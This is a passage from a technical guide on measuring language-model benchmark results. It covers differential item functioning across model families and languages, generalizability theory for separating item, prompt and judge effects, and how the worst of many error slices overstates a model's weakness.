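Logistic regression avoids sorting models into strata. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer from each model's ability score and its group:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

Here group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The evaluator first fits the formula with ability alone, then adds the group term, then the last term, and checks after each addition whether the fit improves more than chance would explain. An improvement from adding β₂ indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF.

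The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. If the odds ratio is 3 among weak models and 1/3 among strong ones, the combined ratio may be close to 1. In the worked example the two ratios were 2.33 and 3, so there is no sign of such a reversal. Logistic regression can detect one, but it assumes that log-odds rise linearly with the ability score and usually needs more models for stable estimates.

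### Anchor items and purification

Both tests need a measure of ability that is itself free of DIF. A common choice is the rest score, the number of correct answers on all items except the one being tested. Leaving that item out keeps it from affecting the ability measure used to test it, but the other items may have DIF too.

If a fifth of a test's items are harder for one model family by 1 on the log-odds scale, and the items are otherwise similar, the family's estimated ability will fall by about 0.2. The evaluator will then match its models with slightly weaker models from other families. Compared with those, the family will look 0.2 better on the unaffected items and only 0.8 worse on the affected ones. Given enough models, a statistical test will flag unaffected items as favouring the family.

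The solution is to match models on anchor items, which work the same way for both groups. Nobody knows beforehand which items those are, so evaluators find them by purification:

1. Measure ability with the whole test and check every item for DIF.
2. Remove the flagged items and measure ability again with the rest.
3. Check every item again, including the removed ones.
4. Repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

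ETS calls this criterion refinement. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers it, along with the flagging rules and minimum sample sizes.

Purification would make little difference in the negation example. Only 40 of the 1,000 items are suspect, and making them harder by 1.18 would lower a family's estimated ability by 0.05. The other 960 items can serve as anchors.

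Purification can't help when most of a test favours one group, because it treats the behaviour of the majority of items as neutral. DIF is always measured relative to the anchor items. If translating a test into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, no item would show DIF, and the models would instead seem less able in Swahili.

### The same questions in different languages

Item response theory offers another test, which compares an item's difficulty as estimated separately in each group. Each fit sets its own zero point, so the anchors have to link the two scales:

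DIF shift = item's difficulty in the focal group − its difficulty in the reference group − average of that difference over the anchors

Dividing the shift by its standard error shows whether it is larger than chance would explain.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) applies this method to translated benchmarks. About 100 open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered MGSM's 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven. The groups are languages, and the same models answered in all of them. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. An item shows DIF if translation changed its difficulty relative to these anchors.

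After a correction for false discoveries, an average of 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF relative to English. The average shift across all tested items was 1.14 log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. On MMLU, the share of items with DIF ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. On MGSM, it was highest in Swahili and Telugu, at 63% each.

These percentages leave out the anchors. MGSM had 63 anchors and 187 tested items, so 48.3% is about 90 items, or 36% of the whole benchmark if none of the anchors had DIF. The anchors were also the items that looked most stable in the same data, so the tested items are less stable than average.

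The order of difficulty was more consistent between languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, so the paper treats science and technology questions as the more stable kind. But these questions also had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. Both results can be true because questions can keep roughly the same order of difficulty even when many of them become much harder. The DIF rate is more important for comparing scores across languages.

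The test can't distinguish a bad translation from a topic on which the models had little training text in that language, so someone who knows both languages has to read the flagged items. If an item is translated well, a real weakness in the models is the more likely explanation.

### Family differences and close rankings

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (September 2026), Zheng and Yang investigated whether DIF between model families can change which of two models ranks higher. They used existing answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). They used the models' names to sort them into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and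 Phi.

To keep related models together, Zheng and Yang split the models into two halves and put all of each owner's models in the same half, where the owner is the account that uploaded them. They chose items using one half, scored the models in the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves.

To choose the items, they first fitted a statistical model with many abilities and no family labels. They then estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family than those abilities predicted. An item's DIF was the gap between the estimates for the family it favoured most and the family it favoured least. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF within each subject and difficulty band, and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's original mix.

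The main comparison used pairs of models that came from different families and owners and scored within one point of each other on the full benchmark. Any shortened test would reverse the order of some of these pairs, so the researchers also drew 1,000 random subtests, each with the same number of items from every subject and difficulty band.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess (points) | Excess with another ability model (points) |
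|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

On four of the benchmarks, between 30.9% and 47.1% of the near-tied pairs reversed, more than on any of the 1,000 random subtests. WinoGrande showed no such excess. If a small lead on the full benchmark gave no information about the order on the low-DIF items, half of the pairs would reverse, and MMLU-Pro came close to that. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed, so the overall rankings hardly changed.

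The existence of this effect is better established than its size. As the last column shows, the excess fell by more than half on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU when Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a directly fitted item response model instead of their faster approximation. Part of the excess is also unrelated to differences between families, since near-tied models from the same family reversed about 10 points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones. In a comparison added after their main analysis, Zheng and Yang accounted for this and found that between 6.7 and 18.0 points remained specific to pairs from different families.

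No model family gained consistently from switching to the low-DIF items. For the same set of Gemma models, the switch raised the average score by 2.0 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.5 points on HellaSwag. The results therefore don't support a general claim that benchmarks favour one family. They also don't show that the low-DIF items measure ability better than the full benchmark.

The DIF of individual items was only partly repeatable. Of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the owners, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half. That is more than the 20% expected by chance, but most of the items did not repeat, so a single flagged item is weak evidence of DIF. WinoGrande's items repeated as well as those of the other benchmarks, which means that stable DIF need not affect close rankings.

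### Reruns of one chatbot are not separate test-takers

DIF methods can also compare models with people. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and a 40-item mathematics section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, took each test 20 times. The analysis treated the resulting 120 sets of answers per test as 120 test-takers.

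The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the entrance exam items. Logistic regression, with a minimum effect size, flagged ten in each set. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged all 20 of those items too, but its published results give the opposite direction for every one, probably because a sign was reversed in one of the analyses. The logistic regression results are more believable because their directions match the raw scores on all ten chemistry items. For example, 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbot runs correctly answered an item about dissolved substances. Logistic regression indicated that the item favoured the students, but the published Mantel-Haenszel result indicated that it favoured the chatbots.

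Zeinfeld and colleagues then ran a placebo test, replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times and repeating both analyses each time. Any DIF found this way is a false alarm. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was too noisy and recommended logistic regression, restricted to items whose results correlate at 0.2 or higher with the rest score. Three chemistry items below that limit caused most of logistic regression's false alarms.

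Their own counts do not support the first conclusion. Across the placebo runs, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged about 3% of the items, less than the 5% that its threshold allows. That kind of noise can't explain why it flagged most of the items when the chatbots were included.

The reruns are a more likely explanation. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.8 on an item, the 120 sets of answers provide about as much information as 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7 independent test-takers. Software that treats all 120 as independent can flag an item because one or two chatbots consistently answer it in a particular way. The placebo test couldn't reveal this problem because its students were all different people. A fairer placebo would take six random students and copy each student's answers 20 times.

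Pooling old and new chatbots also makes success rates harder to interpret. The newer ones scored much higher, so a success rate of 48% might mean that the three newer chatbots almost always passed and the three older ones almost always failed. In that case the item would separate generations of chatbots better than it separates chatbots from people. Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked their method on the older versions alone, and evaluators who pool models should report results for such subgroups separately.

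### Why flagged items are hard to explain

Even well-established DIF may not reflect a fault in the question or a weakness in the model. Maeda and Lu studied its causes using 42,180 English and mathematics items written for US school students. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF. They then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions.

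Words such as "narrator" and "summarize" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "rounded" and "decay" with items that favoured boys. Many of the words came from parts of the curriculum that the tests were supposed to cover. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Those boys must then do better on the remaining items, but the DIF shows up mainly in the writing items because there are fewer of them. Other influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no sensible interpretation.

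The same thing can happen with language models. If a model family is strong on facts and average at logic, a benchmark's few logic puzzles will show DIF against it, because its high score on the factual questions leads the evaluator to expect a higher score on the puzzles too.

Searches for a common feature among flagged items often fail. Zheng and Yang matched 250 items that had high DIF in both halves of the owners with 250 similar items that did not. They had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 label all 500 for features such as spatial or temporal content, without telling the models which items had high DIF. None of the ten main features reliably distinguished the two sets. The cause may be more specific than those labels, or the labels may be wrong, since the researchers did not check them against human experts' labels.

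Experts can too easily find an explanation for why items favour one group. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, two chemistry specialists reviewed the flagged items and concluded that chatbots avoid common student misconceptions but struggle with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. But they already knew which items favoured the chatbots and which favoured the students, and they did not examine the unflagged items, where diagrams and long calculations may be just as common.

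Several explanations for DIF can be tested directly. If one family has memorized an item, its advantage should shrink on a new question of the same kind. If a faulty translation causes the DIF, correcting the translation should remove it. If the benchmark measures an ability that the matching left out, matching on that ability as well should also remove the DIF, but this last check is rarely conclusive. Zheng and Yang allowed for up to 128 dimensions of ability, yet in five of their ten fits the predictions were best at the largest number they tried. Some of the remaining family DIF may therefore have reflected differences in abilities the fits didn't capture.

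### What a family comparison can add for one model

A DIF test compares groups of models, so it cannot be run on the invented model alone. When the focal group is a single model that answers once, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is zero if the model passes the item and infinite if it fails. Rerunning the model gives a usable ratio, but it describes only that model.

A family average can also hide differences between the models within it. The two Mistral variants that Luo and colleagues compared had opposite results on items with the answers A and C, and these would partly cancel out in a test comparing the Mistral family with others.

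The evaluator can compare the relatives' results on all 37 sound negation items at once, which is more sensitive than running 37 separate tests. As with the invented model, the evaluator calculates how far each relative falls short of its expected score. The evaluator then compares the family's average shortfall with that of equally able models from other families. The family's average excludes the invented model because its failures prompted the question.

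If the relatives also fall about 4.5 items short, the cause is probably something they share, such as a base model or training data. If their average shortfall is close to zero, either something in this model's own training caused its shortfall or the original result was partly luck, and the family comparison can't show which.

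## Separating the effects of items, prompts and judges with generalizability theory

All of the invented model's results come from one set of instructions, so they can't show whether it would still do badly on negation with different instructions. When answers are free text, the results may also depend on the judge, the person or language model that scores them. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams marked by several people, splits the variance in scores among items, prompts and judges. It then predicts how precise the scores would be with more of any of them.

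### The object of measurement and its facets

The object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, usually the models. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the prompt wording, the judge or the run. In a crossed design, every model answers every item under every prompt. If each prompt had its own items instead, a low score might come from an awkward prompt or from hard items, and no analysis could separate the two effects.

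A confusing prompt may lower every model's score by the same amount, which is a main effect of the prompt. It may also lower some models' scores more than others, which is an interaction between model and prompt. The variance due to each main effect or interaction is a variance component.

Evaluators treat a facet as random if its levels are interchangeable members of a larger set, and average over them. They treat it as fixed if they care about particular levels, and report a result for each. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) recommends choosing between the two beforehand, by asking whether the reported result will name the level. For example, the number of worked examples in the prompt is a fixed facet if evaluators report "accuracy with two worked examples". Wording is a random facet because evaluators don't normally report accuracy for a particular paraphrase.

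Averaging over a facet that should be fixed can hide a reversal. Li and Ni scored small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, under 16 combinations of wording and option order. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but lost by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points.

The layout of the examples caused most of Llama's drop. Moving the same two examples out of the question's message and into earlier chat turns raised its accuracy from 67% to 89%. An evaluator who had tried only the single-message layout would have reported a weakness that the chat layout mostly removes.

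### Estimating the components in a first study

A first study collects answers under several levels of each facet and estimates the variance components. Suppose that 20 invented models each answer 100 items once under each of five prompts. To measure the model-by-prompt interaction, the evaluator calculates each model's accuracy under each prompt, which gives a table of 20 rows and five columns. The evaluator then subtracts from each entry the value that the model's overall accuracy and the prompt's overall effect would predict. The mean square summarizes what is left:

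mean square = 100 items × sum of squared remainders / ((20 − 1) × (5 − 1))

This would be above zero even if the prompts affected every model equally, because the accuracies contain noise. Its expected value is

residual variance + 100 × model-by-prompt variance

The residual is the variation, including run noise, that no single facet or pair of facets explains. If the model-by-prompt mean square is 0.26 and the residual mean square is 0.06, the model-by-prompt variance is (0.26 − 0.06) / 100 = 0.002. If the model-by-item mean square is 0.31, the model-by-item variance is (0.31 − 0.06) / 5 = 0.05. The divisor is 5 because each model answered each item under five prompts.

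A mixed model, like the one Keller and colleagues used to separate question difficulty from inconsistency, can estimate the same components even when some answers are missing.

### Predicting the error of other designs

A design study uses these components to predict the error of tests that nobody has run yet. When the aim is to compare models, the error variance of a model's score is

model-by-item variance / items + model-by-prompt variance / prompts + residual variance / (items × prompts)

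With 100 items and one prompt, the invented variance components give an error variance of 0.05 / 100 + 0.002 + 0.06 / 100 = 0.0031. Its square root, the standard error, is 5.6 percentage points.

| Items | Prompts | Answers per model | Standard error (points) | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.6 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.83 |
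| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.2 | 0.91 |

Adding items does not reduce the prompt variance, because the number of items does not appear in that term. Using 1,000 items instead of 100 lowers the standard error by only one point, while using five prompts on the original 100 items lowers it by 2.4 points with half as many answers. Two models' scores would have to differ by about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable with 100 items and one prompt, but by only 9 points with five prompts.

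The last column is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from real differences between them:

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

The table assumes a model variance of 0.01, which means that the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points.

This version suits relative decisions, such as which of two models is better. Anything that raises or lowers all the models' scores together cancels out. It does not cancel in an absolute decision, such as whether a model exceeds 80%, because a different choice of items or prompt could have moved the score across the line. The error variance for an absolute decision therefore also includes

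item variance / items + prompt variance / prompts + item-by-prompt variance / (items × prompts)

If these three components are 0.04, 0.001 and 0.005, the standard error with 100 items and one prompt rises from 5.6 to 6.7 points, and the coefficient falls from 0.76 to 0.69.

### Judges who disagree about particular answers

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used this method to study safety verdicts. Four models each replied to 36 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 replies. Three language models then judged whether each reply was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, eight times for each combination. These 50,760 calls cost about $12.

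Disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges largely agreed on how many replies were safe but not on which ones.

This experiment varied the wording of the judges' instructions, so the small figure doesn't measure how the tested models would respond to rewording. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may be more alike than instructions written by different people. Messing therefore treats the estimates for wording as lower bounds.

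According to the design study, using one judge would more than double the error variance of the overall safety rate, while doubling the number of replies would cut it by 39%. Five more runs would make almost no difference. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges and three wordings with a single run would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the one-judge design and lowered the standard error by a further 3%.

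The 43.9% share varies with the judges and the statistical scale. In a later check, it was 60.6% for three leading models and 23.8% for the original three judges. Messing analysed the verdicts on the probability scale, where a change from 99% to 99.9% is tiny. On the log-odds scale, that change is almost six times as large as one from 50% to 60%. Since 94% of the verdicts were "safe", many replies had probabilities near the top of the range, and switching to log-odds raised the share from 44% to 87%. The components stayed in broadly the same order, so their order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

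The disagreements did point to verdicts that were likely to be wrong. In another experiment, nine people judged whether 50 chatbot responses about political institutions favoured one country over another. Three language models judged the same responses under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The more a response's verdicts varied across the combinations, the less often they matched the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). An evaluator can therefore have people check the items with the most varied verdicts first.

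### A small component can cause most of the error

Multiple-choice tests with an answer key don't require a judge, and the items account for much more of the variance. On 200 MMLU questions answered by three models, Messing found that differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject accounted for 43% of the variance. The model-by-item interaction accounted for 21%, run noise for 20%, and the prompt's main effect for only 0.5%.

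These shares describe the variance of a single answer, but a benchmark score averages over 200 items and usually only one prompt. Dividing each share by the number of items or prompts gives 0.22 for item difficulty, 0.11 for the interaction, 0.10 for run noise and 0.5 for the prompt. The prompt therefore contributes more to an absolute score's error than the other three components combined, even though it has the smallest share of the variance of a single answer.

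Messing found that the usual standard error, which ignores the choice of prompt and model, was 57% too small on MMLU. Once a test used all 200 questions, using the rest of the budget for different wordings instead of reruns halved the error. Rewording had little effect on two of the three models, so the problem was less serious for them.

### What more items cannot buy

The same arithmetic limits benchmarks scored by judges. In September 2026, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 scores that nine language models gave to other models' answers. The object of measurement was the system, meaning a model with a particular prompt configuration, and most of the analysis covered 42 systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the generalizability coefficient approaches

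system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

If the only judge is unusually generous to one system, more questions will just measure that generosity more precisely.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, the limit was 0.600, below the conventional standard of 0.8. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. With the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798. On the other three question sets, it was between 0.829 and 0.929, so a single good judge can be enough. To reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 questions, an evaluator would need 25 judges like the original nine, or five like the six current ones.

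Better scoring instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own, which uses a wider scale and supplies reference answers for some questions. In a matched comparison, this cut the number from 18 to three. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.986, though that analysis included only 11 systems. It also introduced an order bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel much of this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

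With the nine original judges and generic instructions, one judge scoring all 80 MT-Bench questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 points or more on a five-point scale. All 17 published improvements that Anand could compare with this figure were smaller, with a median of 0.17. Using MT-Bench's own instructions instead lowered the minimum detectable difference only slightly.

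Design-study predictions about judges can also be tested. Averaging the scores of two judges should halve the system-by-judge variance, and averaging three should reduce it to a third. Anand grouped the judges at random many times and found that the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted variance.

An evaluator who can collect only one judgment per answer can still use several judges by rotating them across the items. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench questions and judge one another's answers. With five judgments per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of judgments. Rotation cancels each judge's average strictness or leniency, but not its deviations from that average on particular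 answers. An evaluator studying a slice also has to balance the rotation within it, because otherwise strict judges may score more than their share of its answers.

### One prompt measures item difficulty poorly

Evaluators looking for systematic failures also need to know which items are hard for a model. In October 2026, Li and Ni tested how well a single prompt configuration shows this. They treated items as the object of measurement and configurations as the random facet. For each model separately, they estimated the reliability of item difficulty, which is the share of the differences between items that would reappear under another configuration. Scoring was deterministic, so run noise did not affect the results.

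One configuration never gave a reliability above 0.65 for any of 15 models on ARC-Easy, or above 0.62 for the 11 models tested on three other benchmarks. Averaging 32 configurations usually gave 0.91 or more. If one configuration has reliability r, the average of K interchangeable configurations has reliability

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Starting from 0.65, five configurations would therefore be enough to reach 0.90.

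Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports a similar pattern in four models. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. Rewording a prompt can therefore change which examples a model fails while leaving its overall score almost unchanged.

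These results concern item difficulty for one model. Difficulties estimated from many models with item response theory are probably more stable, because each model's reaction to a prompt has less influence on them. The results still cast doubt on the list of items that the invented model appears unable to solve. It failed five of the 37 sound negation items in all ten reruns, but it might pass some of those five if the prompt were worded differently.

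### Why studies disagree about the largest source

Percentages from different studies are often shares of different totals. Zhu and colleagues report that differences between judges caused more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. This is about twice the share that Messing found for disagreement about particular replies, but it is a share of the variance of a benchmark average, and averaging over questions shrinks the other sources of variance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the five models, differences in judges' strictness made up 22% of the variance of a single score and 96% of the variance of an average over 80 questions with one judge.

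The effect of a judge's general strictness also depends on the kind of decision. Zhu and colleagues analyse each model's score separately, so a judge who is strict with every model adds to the variance. Anand compares systems with one another, so a judge's general strictness cancels out.

Changing the object of measurement can have a similar effect. Anand treated one model with three prompt configurations as three systems, so differences due to the prompt counted as real differences between systems. Prompt differences made up 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench. Treating the model itself as the object of measurement lowered the nine-judge limit from 0.600 to 0.404.

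A generalizability coefficient also depends on how different the models or answers are. Among ten leading models, real differences between them made up only 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, so the coefficient would be low however careful the judges were. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect for KR-20, a common reliability statistic. In simulations with a constant judge error rate of 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A standard error in points is easier to compare between studies because it does not depend on this spread.

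Studies differ in how much they vary the prompt. Close paraphrases usually change a score less than adding worked examples or changing their layout, so a low prompt variance applies only to prompts like the ones in the study.

### Estimates from few prompts or judges

A study with one judge and one prompt can't show how much the choice of either affects scores, however many items it includes. Two or three judges or prompts allow only a very imprecise estimate. Zhu simulated 200 studies that each used three phrasings of the judge's instructions. In one scenario, the true variance due to phrasing was 0.175. The estimates averaged 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183, so the estimates from many individual studies would have been badly wrong.

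Messing nevertheless recommends a pilot study with at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs, partly because a pilot of this size gives estimates of prompt variance that are off by less than 4% on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, which is taken over many simulated studies, so the estimate from a single pilot can be off by more. Such a pilot can reveal a dominant source of error, but it can't establish that wording has no effect.

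Subtracting mean squares can also produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. This tends to happen when the true component is close to zero or there is little data. Anand reports such estimates as zero but keeps the negative values when calculating error, so that rounding them up does not distort the result. Mixed models often return exactly zero instead. In either case, the true component may be greater than zero but too small for the study to detect.

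Repeated runs show how much a judge varies only if each run produces a new response, so evaluators should check that it does. Anand discovered that 99.8% of the repeated calls had at first returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Bias that all the judges share

These methods measure disagreement, so they cannot detect a bias that every judge shares. Suppose the negation questions had free-text answers, and every judge overlooked the word "not" when reading them. The judges would all mark correct answers wrong. Because they all agreed, the estimated judge variance would be zero, and the tested model would seem unable to handle negation.

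Adding judges and items can therefore make results much more repeatable without making them much more accurate. Anand compared language model judges with three human experts on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Every design identified the experts' top three systems only slightly more often than chance.

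An evaluator can detect some biases by varying the right condition. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends swapping the order of two answers, because a judge that favours whichever comes first will then pick the other answer. Other biases can be detected only with answers whose correct score is already known. Zhu built 210 short answers from checklists of scientific claims, so the claims in each answer were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Because its errors were almost all in one direction, rerunning it would not have removed them.

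### Studying the gap instead of the score

The components so far describe the overall score, so they don't directly measure the gap in accuracy between negation items and other items. A wording that lowers accuracy equally on all items changes the score but not the gap. Another wording could remove a 12-point gap on the 37 negation items and raise the overall score by less than half a point. The evaluator should therefore calculate the gap under each wording and analyze that instead of the overall score. The kind of item is then a fixed facet, because the claim is specifically about negation, while the wordings and the items of each kind are random facets.

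Suppose the evaluator runs the invented model once under each of five new wordings:

| Wording | Ordinary items right | Negation items right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 27 of 37 (73.0%) | 13.0 |
| B | 81% | 24 of 37 (64.9%) | 16.1 |
| C | 87% | 29 of 37 (78.4%) | 8.6 |
| D | 85% | 28 of 37 (75.7%) | 9.3 |
| E | 86% | 26 of 37 (70.3%) | 15.7 |
| Average | 85% | 26.8 of 37 (72.4%) | 12.6 |

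Wording B lowered scores across the whole test, but most of that drop cancels out of the gap. The average gap is 12.6 points. Item response theory predicted 30.5 right answers out of 37, or 82.4%, so about 2.6 points of the gap arise because these items are harder. The remaining 10 points are close to the 9-point shortfall in the ten reruns with the original wording, so the problem does not seem specific to that wording. A more careful analysis would recalculate the expected score for each wording, since a prompt that makes ordinary items harder should also lower the expected score on negation items.

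To estimate how much the gap depends on wording, the evaluator has to subtract the run-noise variance from the variance of the five gaps, which is about 12 squared points. The earlier reruns imply that run noise alone should produce a variance of about 18. The estimated wording variance is therefore −6, which the evaluator would report as zero. But with only five wordings, the true standard deviation of the gap across wordings could still be as high as 9 points.

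A design study can predict the error in the gap just as it did for the overall score. Leaving aside the small error from the ordinary items, the error variance is

item variance / negation items + wording variance / wordings + run noise / (negation items × wordings)

The ten reruns give an item variance of 0.127 and a run noise variance of 0.067 for the 37 items. The evaluator might cautiously guess that the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.0025.

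| Negation items | Wordings | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 37 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 37 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 150 | 5 | 3.8 |

Going from one wording to five reduces the standard error, but adding more wordings reduces it only slightly further because every run uses the same 37 items. Using 150 negation items with the same five wordings would reduce the standard error to 3.8 points.

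## Searching for patterns among failures without being misled by the search

The checks on the invented model have so far not accounted for how the evaluator chose to focus on negation. The evaluator settled on it after sorting the model's answers in 60 ways, by topic, length, format and wording. With 60 slices, at least one will probably look bad even if the model has no particular weakness, so the evidence about negation has to be judged alongside the other 59.

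### Where slices come from

Slice discovery is the search for kinds of item on which a model does badly. The easiest way to start is with a benchmark's existing labels. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, grouped the mathematics problems in MathCAMPS by the 49 school standards they test. They flagged a standard if a model made at least one error for every two right answers. GPT-4o had one flagged standard, which contained 11% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which contained 38%. The rule ignores difficulty, so a flagged standard may simply be hard for every model.

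Labels can reveal only the patterns that someone thought to label. One alternative is to turn each item's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and cluster the items by their embeddings. Another is to have a language model read the errors and describe what they share. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), for example, uses a language model to sort errors by the missing skill.

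Stringham and colleagues tested whether such methods could rediscover weaknesses already known from the labels, scoring each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). GPT-4o, given only the wrong answers, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 on seven sets of errors. A method based on embeddings averaged between 2.4 and 3.1. The scoring did not penalize methods for describing false weaknesses.

The groups also depend heavily on who or what does the grouping. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compares automatic groupings of errors with human ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. On real data, language models scored between 0.07 and 0.17, and embedding clusters scored 0.05 or less. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image models, human users also differed, forming different hypotheses about the same slice of data.

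Still, real errors do cluster. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports that three simple text filters caught 52% of one Qwen model's errors in writing MLIR, a programming language used in compilers. Searching for patterns is worthwhile, but a plausible description of a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

### The worst slice usually looks worse than it is

If 60 independent slices were unrelated to a model's errors, their z-scores would still vary by chance, and the lowest would average about −2.3. After the audit, the negation slice's z-score was −2.17, which is no more extreme than the lowest of 60 unrelated slices would typically be.

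Even when the worst slice reflects a real weakness, its measured size is usually too large, because part of it is luck that won't carry over to new items. This is a form of regression to the mean, which statisticians call the winner's curse when it affects the best or worst of many candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its average size:

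overstatement = κ × noise variance / √(true variance + noise variance)

Here κ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of candidates. For 60 candidates, κ is 2.32. The true variance measures how much the real effects differ between candidates.

The 37 sound negation items fell 12.2 percentage points short of their expected score, with a standard error of 5.6 points. Suppose all 60 slices were this noisy and their true shortfalls averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the slice with the largest measured shortfall would then appear to fall 17.4 points short, of which 7.7 points would be real and the rest noise.

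An evaluator can correct for this by shrinking each measured shortfall:

shrunken shortfall = measured shortfall × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Under the same assumptions, the negation shortfall shrinks from 12.2 points to 5.4. To estimate the true variance, the evaluator takes the variance of all 60 measured shortfalls and subtracts the part due to noise. If nothing is left, the evaluator has no evidence that the 60 slices really differ.

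Hu and Tang studied this effect in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In another experiment, the average overstatement on 16 items was 5.0 points, and shrinking the winners' measured advantages brought the average to within 0.6 points of the truth.

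Shrinking gives a better estimate but not a valid confidence interval. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method for computing one that works even when the candidates are related, as overlapping slices are.

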